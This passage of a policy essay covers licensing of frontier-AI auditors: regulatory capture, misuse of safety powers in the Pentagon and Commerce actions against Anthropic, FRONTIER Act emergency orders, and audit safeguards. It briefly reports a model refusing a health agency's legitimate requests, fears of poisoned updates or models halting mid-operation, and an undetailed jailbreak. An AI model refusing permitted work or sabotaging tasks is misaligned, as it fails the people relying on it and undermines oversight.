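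The majority did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. It reasoned that professional standards and private interests can blend in ways that professionals find hard to see. Courts also avoid questioning officials' motives after each decision, so the protection has to come from how a state sets up the board. A supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions as well as the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change those decisions. An unused power of review is not enough, and the supervisor cannot be active in the same market.

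Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that the board was plainly a state agency and that this settled the matter. He asked how many dentists it takes to control a board, and whether a dentist who stops practising while serving a short term on the board still counts as active in the market. He added that a board of accountants would be less tempted to favour dentists but would know little about dentistry. Supervision partly solves this last problem, because experts can make proposals while someone with no stake in them makes the final decision. But that person has to understand the proposals, and the FAA had difficulty understanding Boeing's software.

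California's SB 813 sets up a better structure than the dental board's. Engineers from AI companies sit on the working groups that advise the agency, but the agency decides who may act as an independent verification organization (IVO). This advantage would disappear if officials adopted advice they could not judge.

### What licensing does to prices and quality

The share of American workers who need a state licence rose from less than 5% in the early 1950s to 25% in 2008, according to *Prepared Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Furman, 2016). Jason Furman, then President Obama's chief economist, testified that most research had not found that stricter licensing improved quality, health or safety. In a 2015 White House report, stricter rules went with higher prices in nine of 11 studies and with better quality in only two of 12, according to Reason, a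 libertarian magazine. For example, stricter rules for dental hygienists and assistants raised the price of a dental visit by 7% to 11%, according to a passage of the report quoted by the John Locke Foundation.

Kleiner and Soltas compared occupations that some American states license and others do not, such as opticians and electricians. They estimate that licensing raises wages by 15% and cuts employment by 29%. After accounting for improvements in the quality of work, they estimate a net loss of 12% of the occupation's total value to workers and customers. Workers bear about 70% of this loss, because higher pay only partly makes up for the time they spend qualifying. In *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, Hartley and Kleiner (2026) use surveys covering 44 countries to estimate that licensed workers earn 6% to 19% more.

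Some of the evidence favours licensing. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses these differences in timing to show that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 7% to 8%. Kleiner and Soltas also think licensing probably does more good than harm in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, but they extrapolate this from occupations that only some states license.

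The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 entries for research on licensing and quality, and classes five as positive, 12 as showing no effect, nine as mixed and three as negative. The institute campaigns against licensing, and the five positive results do not support its position. But the list mixes florists with doctors and online reviews with death rates, so the totals are little guide to the effect of licensing in any one occupation.

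Furman thought the case for licensing was strongest where bad work can do serious harm and customers cannot easily judge quality in advance. Audits of frontier AI meet both conditions. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing causes a net loss, but they measure its benefit by what customers will pay for better work and assume that the work affects nobody else. That assumption fails for AI, because the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have been its customers. The research is still a good reason to ask what each entry requirement adds to safety, because stricter requirements have often raised prices without improving the work.

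### The charge against AI developers

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

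Lyons (2026) makes the economic argument in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The administration was considering government approval of new models before release. Lyons argues that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb the cost much more easily than start-ups, and that developers would have to standardise their products to get approval, leaving them less to compete on. He notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. Lyons accepts that Altman's concern about safety is genuine but says the request surprised economists less than it surprised most people.

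Lyons gives no figures for the cost, which depends heavily on whether a company has to wait for approval. If the small developer in the example spends $400 million a year (about $33 million a month), mostly on computing and staff, a one-month wait could cost it several times the $5 million audit fee. His argument is therefore stronger against compulsory approval than against the FRONTIER Act's audits, which would not normally delay a release.

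### Whether size thresholds protect start-ups

Supporters of regulation can reply that the rules need not apply to small developers. OpenAI backed licences only for the most capable future models, in comments cited in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a report by the NTIA, a federal agency. Engine, which represents start-ups, warned in the same consultation that compulsory licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies.

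The recent laws and bills exempt small developers. Illinois requires audits only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom a $5 million fee would be less than 1% of revenue. The FRONTIER Act's audit requirement applies only above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years. A start-up that trains a modest model, or builds a product on someone else's, would not need an audit. It would even gain a small advantage because its larger rivals would have to pay for theirs, so a company that wanted to keep out start-ups would be unlikely to choose this rule.

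The exemption helps a company less if it is trying to catch up with the leaders, because it must spend billions and will soon cross the threshold. The small developer in the example, with $75 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over three years, is already over it. The audit would cost 20% of its revenue but only about 1% of its spending. Investors who can provide $400 million a year can probably provide $405 million, so the cost of computing will keep out far more challengers than audit fees will.

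Crossing a threshold can still be awkward because the developer takes on the full cost of audits at once. A developer that already meets the spending threshold and has earned $49 million over three years could sign a $2 million contract, cross the revenue threshold, and then owe $5 million a year for audits. It might postpone the contract for a few months, but turning away customers for longer would hurt a growing company more than the fee.

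The FRONTIER Act's top tier has a more serious problem. Companies that are already very large would have a year to retain an IVO, but one that reaches that size later would have only 90 days. Stricter terms for newcomers are one of Yandle's clues, although the longer period also has an innocent explanation, because hardly any licensed auditors will exist at first. A newcomer might also find that the few licensed auditors are busy with its established rivals.

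Thresholds also don't help where audits bring a legal benefit. Ball's voluntary scheme protects certified developers from many lawsuits, so a small developer that cannot afford certification still faces lawsuits that its larger, certified competitor avoids. Rewarding audits with legal protection instead of requiring them can therefore make their fixed cost a bigger barrier.

### New auditors and the cost of registering

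Fixed costs also weigh more heavily on small auditors than on large ones. Each of ten auditors might have to pay $500,000 to $1 million a year for AB 1405's register. That is 10% to 20% of the income of a research group with $5 million a year, but at most 0.02% of the revenue of an accounting firm with $5 billion. Letting accountants rely on their own profession's standards spares them a second set of rules, but it also makes it easier for an established profession to enter the market.

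Requirements for experience or accreditation could do more harm than fees. BSA complained that SB 813 asks for neither. In a field only a few years old, requiring long experience would favour the few groups that developers already hire, so developers' past choices would help determine who could audit them in future. In accounting, the Institute for Justice lists three studies, including two on a rule that required more hours of college education, and none found that stricter licensing improved quality.

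Keeping out some auditors may be good for the public, however. The small firms that stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act were worse on average than those that stayed. In car testing and credit ratings, new competition made existing firms more lenient when their customers chose and paid them. Entry rules that leave few AI auditors are therefore not necessarily too strict. Giving existing auditors a say in who else can enter would be more worrying. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on licences. If employees of licensed IVOs sat on these panels, they would be judging potential competitors, as the dentists did.

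### Evidence that would show capture

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois audits, which they will have to pay for. They may believe that audits reduce risk, prefer them to stricter rules, or expect them to burden a rival. They may have more than one of these motives, and none of them shows whether the rule is sound.

Some versions of the accusation are also impossible to disprove, because they treat both a company's support for regulation and its losses from regulation as evidence of capture. In June 2026 a federal order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, and Out of Control suggested that even this might advance the company's strategy, because the order set a precedent for licensing.

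The claim that Anthropic was inventing dangers has become harder to defend. Platformer reported that the company's Mythos model was so good at exploiting software weaknesses that the administration began to consider reviewing new models before release. (The columnist discloses a fiancé who works at Anthropic.) The administration had strong political reasons to keep dismissing the danger. Its change of mind makes fear-mongering a poor explanation for the whole debate, though it does not show that licensing is the right response.

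The dental case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires evidence of intent. Dentists complained about prices more than injuries, and the board acted before anyone had reported an injury. A dentist led the inquiry, and the board avoided the courts that could have overruled it. Comparable evidence about AI might be an internal message in which a developer supports a requirement because smaller rivals cannot meet it, or a developer's lobbying against a cheaper test that officials had found equally good.

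The agency's decisions on auditors could provide the same kind of evidence. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report under the FRONTIER Act would cover barriers to new IVOs, but a list of barriers would not show which ones protect the public. A more revealing test would be to give rejected applicants and licensed auditors the same model with known flaws. If the rejected applicants found as many of the flaws as the licensed auditors, the entry rules would be protecting the licensed auditors and not the public.

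## Officials using safety claims against disfavoured firms

North Carolina's dentists used a public power against their competitors. Politicians and the officials who answer to them can also misuse safety powers, perhaps to punish a company that has criticised them or to win a concession from another country. Closer political control, such as the SEC has over the PCAOB, makes such misuse easier.

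### How an official could hurt a firm

An official can act directly against a disfavoured firm, for example by banning a product until the firm fixes an alleged danger. The firm then knows who gave the order and can usually challenge it in court.

Pressure on the firm's auditor is harder to detect. An official who controls the auditor's licence can hint that a favourable report would be unwelcome, and the auditor can then fail the firm on grounds that look technical. In the earlier example, an auditor expects $10 million from one client and $40 million from the others. A harsh report on that client costs the auditor $5 million on average in lost fees, while losing its licence would cost the full $50 million. If it believes that passing the client adds more than 10 percentage points to its chance of losing the licence, it expects to lose less money by failing the client, whatever the audit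 found. The threat of revocation was the best protection against lenient audits in that example, but an official can use it just as effectively to obtain an unfairly harsh one.

Officials can also license auditors selectively. The FRONTIER Act would require every IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, where most qualified people have worked. An official could apply the rule strictly to an auditor that a disfavoured developer wants to hire and loosely to others. A very large developer whose auditor lost its licence would have to find a replacement among very few auditors or risk daily fines. The developer would have no accusation to contest, because the official would have acted only against the auditor.

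### Why a false safety claim is hard to disprove

An official who says a model will sometimes help with a serious cyberattack needs only one failure to prove it, which is far less evidence than the developer needs to rebut it. If the model helps with probability p each time somebody asks, the chance that n independent tests find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure, and the result covers only the kinds of request that the testers thought of.

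An honest regulator benefits from the same imbalance, and few people would want a regulator to wait for proof of a catastrophe. But the imbalance means developers need to know what level of risk is too high. The test in the FRONTIER Act is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't give a number for either, so no amount of testing can settle a dispute over whether a model is too risky.

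Secret evidence makes officials' safety claims harder to challenge. A developer that has not seen the evidence can't repeat the test, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Officials may still have good reason for secrecy, because publishing a way around a model's safeguards could help attackers.

A safety claim can also be true and still serve as a pretext. If five companies' models share a flaw and an official acts against only one, the question is whether the official would have treated a favoured company the same way on the same evidence. American law on retaliation uses a similar test. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government must show that it would have done the same anyway.

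### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

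The dates below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and, for the parallel case in Washington, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses |
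| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth orders the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and bars military contractors from any commercial activity with it |
| 2 March | Under Secretary Emil Michael writes a four-page risk memo |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal designation |
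| 4 March | Anthropic receives notice of the designation; Michael emails Amodei that the two sides are "very close here" on a contract |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | The California court blocks the government's actions while the case continues |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a second designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
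| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington rules for the government |

Michael argued in his memo that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines, and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in an operation. A military commander would have good reason to dislike such an arrangement.

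Anthropic replied that its restrictions existed only in the contract. It could not see what the department typed into Claude, or change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The department and its cloud providers tested every new version before use. Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection to the operation, and had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

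The government's explanation changed during the lawsuit. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped this claim and concentrated on updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model, but said Anthropic was different because the department could no longer trust it.

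The fear of a poisoned update has some basis. Testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, and a model that nobody can switch off remotely may still refuse a task because of its training. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some of a public health agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But any AI supplier's model could fail in these ways. If that risk justified the designation, the department would also need a reason for not designating Anthropic's competitors.

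### Two courts reach opposite results

Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Trump had called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Hegseth announced the designation before anyone had written the risk assessment. Three days before the announcement, he had threatened to invoke a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

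The department also skipped steps that the law required. Its own regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The department had to explain to Congress which milder measures it had considered, but its letters did not do so. Anthropic did not see the department's case against it until after suing. Lin concluded that an earlier hearing could have corrected the department's central mistake about what Anthropic could do to an installed model.

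Hegseth had made another designation on 3 March under a 2018 law on federal supply chains, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Challenges to that designation go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

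In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. It also took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" mid-operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

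The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin thought that a supplier who argues openly about a contract is not an adversary. The 2018 law is much broader, covering "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other government contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

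The wording explains only part of the disagreement between the courts. Lin saw no reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its models, while the majority in Washington found much the same fear reasonable. They also disagreed about the government's motive. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

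Both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but the harm to Anthropic could go well beyond losing one customer. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but by then Lin had blocked most of the measures.

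### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's next dispute with the government concerned a more familiar safety question. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter on 12 June 2026 ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The government lifted the controls at the end of June.

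Both sides agreed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, but they disagreed about how serious it was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help to make a cyberweapon work, and that the government turned to export controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor software weaknesses. It said that the government had known about these weaknesses before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

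If Amazon was the source, the government is somewhat less likely to have invented the danger. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Both a real flaw and a wish to punish the company may have motivated the order.

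The government did not publish the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export control rules, under which the department can require a licence immediately by writing to a company. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if existing law covered it. Rozenshtein supported Anthropic in the Pentagon case, but he considers the legal argument for the June order plausible.

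The order may also have made some computer systems less safe. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that allied governments were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems and lost access to it overnight. Under a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier, no supplier should be able to cut off AI that American forces depend on.

### What the cases can show about licensed auditors

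The two cases are mainly evidence of what can happen when officials have a security power and few outsiders can check the facts. In March a single negotiator supplied the entire risk assessment, and in June the public heard two incompatible descriptions of the same jailbreak. The cases are only indirect evidence of how officials would treat a licensed auditor, because neither involved one. Both also concern the same company and administration, whose relations were unusually bad.

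An independent auditor might have helped in June by testing the jailbreak on Fable and its competitors, and the result would have been useful whichever side was right. But under the FRONTIER Act, an official of the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter, would issue the auditor's licence. An auditor about to contradict the department would have to consider the risk of losing that licence and, with it, its other clients.

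### Pressing a licensed firm to drop a customer

The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that licenses insurers. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in February 2018, she urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against gun control. According to the NRA, she also privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated breaches if they stopped insuring gun groups.

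Vullo's agency had a legitimate complaint, because some insurance sold under the NRA's name broke state law by covering people who shot someone intentionally. But when Lloyd's and two other firms settled with the agency, they agreed not to provide even lawful insurance programmes endorsed by the NRA. The justices ruled unanimously that, if the NRA's account was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group but may not use power over licensed firms to punish it for its views.

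The same rule would protect a developer if an official told IVOs to drop it because of its public statements. Judge Lin cited the *Vullo* decision when she rejected the government's argument that a contract dispute could not involve protected speech. However, the developer would need evidence of a threat, and the threat might be a single phone call to an auditor who has strong reasons not to disclose it. The rule would also do little for a developer that officials disliked for reasons unrelated to speech, for example because it competed with a friend's company. In 2025 an appeals court held that the NRA could not recover damages from Vullo personally, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. Officials may therefore have limited reason to fear lawsuits over new forms of pressure.

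Hegseth's order of 27 February barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", trying to do openly what Vullo had allegedly done in private. Taken literally, the order would have stopped an accounting firm with Pentagon contracts from auditing the company. The government later conceded that no law authorised the ban, but it never withdrew the ban, and its lawyer refused to agree to a court order against it. Several law firms had meanwhile warned contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and even an unlawful order can isolate a firm for as long as its partners think it is safer to obey.

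### Protecting a favoured firm from its critics

Officials can also misuse a safety power to protect a company. Wirecard, a German payments firm, joined the country's leading share index in 2018 and became a source of national pride. In early 2019 the Financial Times reported evidence of false accounting at Wirecard. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded in February by banning new bets against the company's shares for two months, saying it wanted to protect confidence in the market. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and against short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. In June 2020 Wirecard, whose accounts the auditor EY had approved for years, admitted that 1.9 billion euros probably did not exist, and it collapsed within days.

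BaFin had some grounds for suspicion, because short sellers sometimes spread false stories and Munich prosecutors had passed on allegations of market manipulation. Nobody has shown that BaFin knew of the fraud, but it acted against the critics before finding out whether they were right. Investors could easily take the ban as a sign that the company was sound. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists a few months after the collapse.

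If an auditor published a damaging report on a popular national developer, an AI licensing agency could call the disclosure a security breach and suspend the auditor's licence while it investigated. Even if the agency later cleared the auditor, other auditors would be more careful about what they published.

### Safety rules as bargaining tools

On 29 January 2026 President Trump threatened to withdraw American certification from aircraft made in Canada, because Canada had not yet certified several business jets made by Gulfstream, an American company. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft. An airworthiness certificate is supposed to show that a design is safe, and Canada's delay in certifying Gulfstream's jets could not make Canadian aircraft less safe.

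The misuse was easy to recognise because Trump announced his reason. A more discreet official could order a new safety review of the same aircraft and let it drag on. The FAA would then have to show that the review was unnecessary, which would be awkward because some critics already think the agency is too trusting.

The dispute over beef hormones produced a way to test a safety claim without proving a bad motive. In the 1980s, Europe banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada accused it of protecting its own farmers. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require governments to base food safety measures on a risk assessment. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that Europe had not done so, because its studies suggested that the hormones could pose a general cancer risk but did not assess the residues in meat from treated cattle. The judges also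 overturned a finding that the ban was disguised protectionism, because European consumers' fears were genuine.

Under this approach, the complaining country has to show that the officials' evidence fails to support the measure they chose. It does not have to prove what they were thinking. A government can still act cautiously by relying on a respectable minority of scientists or, where the science is insufficient, by taking provisional measures while it looks for better evidence.

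The approach would have required an assessment of the particular danger in the Anthropic cases. Michael's memo described what a hostile supplier might do, without explaining how Anthropic could do it. To justify the June order, the department would have had to show that the jailbreak made it necessary to remove all foreign access to both models. The approach is hard to enforce, though. Europe kept its ban after losing the case and accepted American tariffs on about $117 million of its exports a year.

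### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The restriction could cover development and internal use as well as release. The Secretary would begin with a provisional order and could then replace it with a final one:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
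|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding with the facts and main reasons |
| Technical assessment | Not required | Required if the Secretary has published relevant methods |
| Maximum length | 45 days | 90 days, renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding each time |
| Court review | None before a final order, except for some constitutional claims | By a federal court in Washington |
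| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must let the developer respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing inside the department, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary may choose the officer who conducts the hearing. The department must hand over all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard.

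Anthropic would have had more procedural protection under these rules. It learned the basis for its designation only by suing, but under the bill it would have received the evidence at the hearing. The bill also requires every order to state what the developer must do for the Secretary to lift it. The Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days, with a statement of its basis, and may not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

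The delay in court review is the main weakness. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 23 days after the formal designation. Under the bill, a developer could not get ordinary court review until there was a final order, and would never get it if the Secretary let a provisional order lapse. The June controls lasted less than three weeks, so an order of the same length could end before the department had to decide on the hearing. A 45-day suspension can do lasting damage if it falls just before a product launch or a sale of shares. A developer that ignored the order could face a fine of up to $10 million a day or, for a wilful violation, prison.

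The exception for constitutional claims applies to arguments that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It might not cover a developer that accepts the law but argues that the Secretary used it to punish criticism, although that argument succeeded in California. Judges could read the exception more broadly.

The bill also would not clearly stop the Secretary from singling out one company. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information that people can already get from public sources, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's point that GPT-5.5 could do the same would therefore not exclude Fable from the definition. A court might still find it arbitrary to suspend one model but not equally capable ones, but only once there was a final order to review.

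The Secretary can also act without a finding or referral from an IVO, and need only consult the under secretary who licenses IVOs. This saves time in a real emergency, but it also means one politically appointed official could suspend a model against the advice of both the IVO and the department's own experts.

### Whether a statute would restrain officials

Supporters of a statute can point to the clause that would make emergency orders the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue if an official tried another way. This would be a large change from export control law, which exempts most decisions from the usual rules on judicial review and has no 45-day limit.

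Ball regards the administration's improvised restrictions as licensing without the protections of a licensing law. He called the June order "baffling", according to Just Security. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Two days before the June letter arrived, Amodei had similarly asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

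Several of these supporters had already backed Anthropic in court. Ball and Fathom, the organisation behind the term IVO, signed a brief for the company in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, and the libertarian Cato Institute joined another brief. But the California ruling supports their argument. Judge Lin could compare the department's actions with a legal definition and a list of required steps, and she based much of her decision on the steps it had skipped.

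The opposing view is that a licensing law would give officials another power to use against firms they disfavour. The Pentagon's statute contained a definition and required steps, but Hegseth announced the designation before his staff had taken those steps. When one designation failed in court, another survived under a more broadly worded law. An official with several powers can choose the one with the weakest conditions.

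The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is meant to prevent this, but it applies only when the official relies on an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets a high threshold for such a risk, so an official could avoid the clause by claiming a smaller danger, and would then have more freedom to act than if the danger were catastrophic. The supply chain designations concerned sabotage of military systems, so they would probably fall outside the clause. The government could also describe an order like the one in June as a way of keeping sensitive technology from foreigners.

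A permanent licensing scheme would also create opportunities for pressure that an emergency power does not. An emergency order needs a reason, and it is public or soon becomes known. An agency has to deal with an auditor's licence regularly, so an official can delay an application or ask for more documents without issuing an order. Companies that expect this may stop criticising the government. In the California case, 38 employees of leading AI companies warned that the Pentagon's actions would discourage experts from discussing the risks openly.

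The case for a statute is therefore stronger for direct orders than for auditors' licences. Officials already have broad powers to restrict a model, and the bill's emergency procedure would limit some of those powers, though it should let a court hear a claim of retaliation at once. Officials do not yet have power over the livelihood of a frontier developer's auditor, but the FRONTIER Act would give that power to the department that sent the June letter.

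## Which safeguards work, and which of them the AI laws contain

The American AI laws mostly lack the best-tested safeguards against lenient auditing, which are assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks. Researchers have tested these in a randomised experiment. Legislators more readily require published reports and limit job moves, though the evidence for these measures is weaker.

### Assigning the auditor by lot

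A company that cannot choose its auditor cannot reward a lenient one with next year's contract. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that this matters, although it tested assigning auditors to companies together with three other changes.

An agency could choose each developer's auditor itself or draw one by lot. Choosing lets it match an auditor's skills to the developer's main risks, but also lets an official send the harshest auditor to a disfavoured company. A lottery prevents that, provided the agency has published the entry criteria and applies them to everyone.

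A simple lottery would work badly in a small market. If each of six developers independently drew one of three auditors, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one auditor got no clients, and an auditor without clients could hardly keep its expert staff. Randomly assigning exactly two developers to each auditor solves this. Terms of several years would give auditors time to learn a developer's systems, and each auditor would know that a successor might find what it had missed.

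The main drawback is that auditors can no longer win clients by doing better work. That objection helped defeat a similar plan for credit ratings.

### The 2010 plan to assign credit rating agencies

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment to the financial reform bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. A new board under the SEC would have chosen which credit rating agency gave the first rating to each structured finance product, such as a mortgage-backed security. Investor representatives would have held most of the seats. The board could have used a lottery or given more work to agencies whose earlier ratings had proved accurate. Issuers could still have bought extra ratings from agencies they chose.

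Negotiators from the two houses replaced the board with a study. The SEC had two years to examine the conflict of interest, and then had to create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. It had to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012, setting out several options without recommending the Senate's. The SEC held a public discussion in May 2013 and tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in 2014, but it never created an assignment system.

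Rating agencies and other critics argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might mistake a rating from an assigned agency for a government endorsement. Paying agencies by results was also difficult, because a bond can take years to default. These objections are reasonable, but the SEC never ran a trial to test whether they outweighed the benefits.

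Congress had set a deadline for the study but not for the rule. The FRONTIER Act also leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to an agency, the Commerce Department, but gives it 180 days to write them. The department could still meet that deadline with weak rules.

### Paying auditors from a common fund

California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's middle tier forbid fees that depend on the result of an audit. This stops clients from openly paying for a favorable result, but their main leverage is the next contract, which they can still withhold from a strict auditor.

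If all the audited companies pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, an auditor's income no longer depends on satisfying one client. The fund can also ensure that fees cover the cost of the work, which they often did not in Gujarat. The evidence comes from the same experiment, in which companies did not choose their auditors, so nobody knows how much a fund would achieve if they did.

Six very large developers paying $5 million each would raise $30 million a year, about 0.15% of the minimum AI spending that would put them in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Setting the fee is harder, because there is no market price. If it is too low, auditors will skip work. An official who controls the fund could also withhold money from an unwelcome auditor. A formula in the statute would reduce that danger, as long as no politically controlled agency had to approve the budget, the way the SEC approves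 the PCAOB's.

### Back-checks and a separate inspector

Back-checks can catch invented results as well as lenient ones. Suppose a second team repeats one in five of an auditor's tests, chosen at random. That team has a 20% chance of exposing an auditor that invented one result, a 67% chance if the auditor invented five and an 89% chance if it invented ten. In the earlier example, a 12% chance of exposure was enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating, if revocation always followed. These figures assume that a repeated test gives a clear answer, but AI models can respond differently to the same request.

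The experiment in Gujarat tied auditors' pay to the results of the back-checks. Medicare's validation surveys had less direct consequences for accreditors, and state inspectors kept finding serious deficiencies that accreditors had missed. Catching bad audits may therefore achieve little if the auditor faces no consequences.

Repeating a fifth of the tests would add perhaps a fifth to the cost of testing and give more outsiders access to a confidential model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary could order a developer to "obtain" an extra assessment, or order a licensed IVO to prepare one. If the developer picked the second auditor, the check would be a poor test of the first, so the department should name a different IVO, and preferably pay it.

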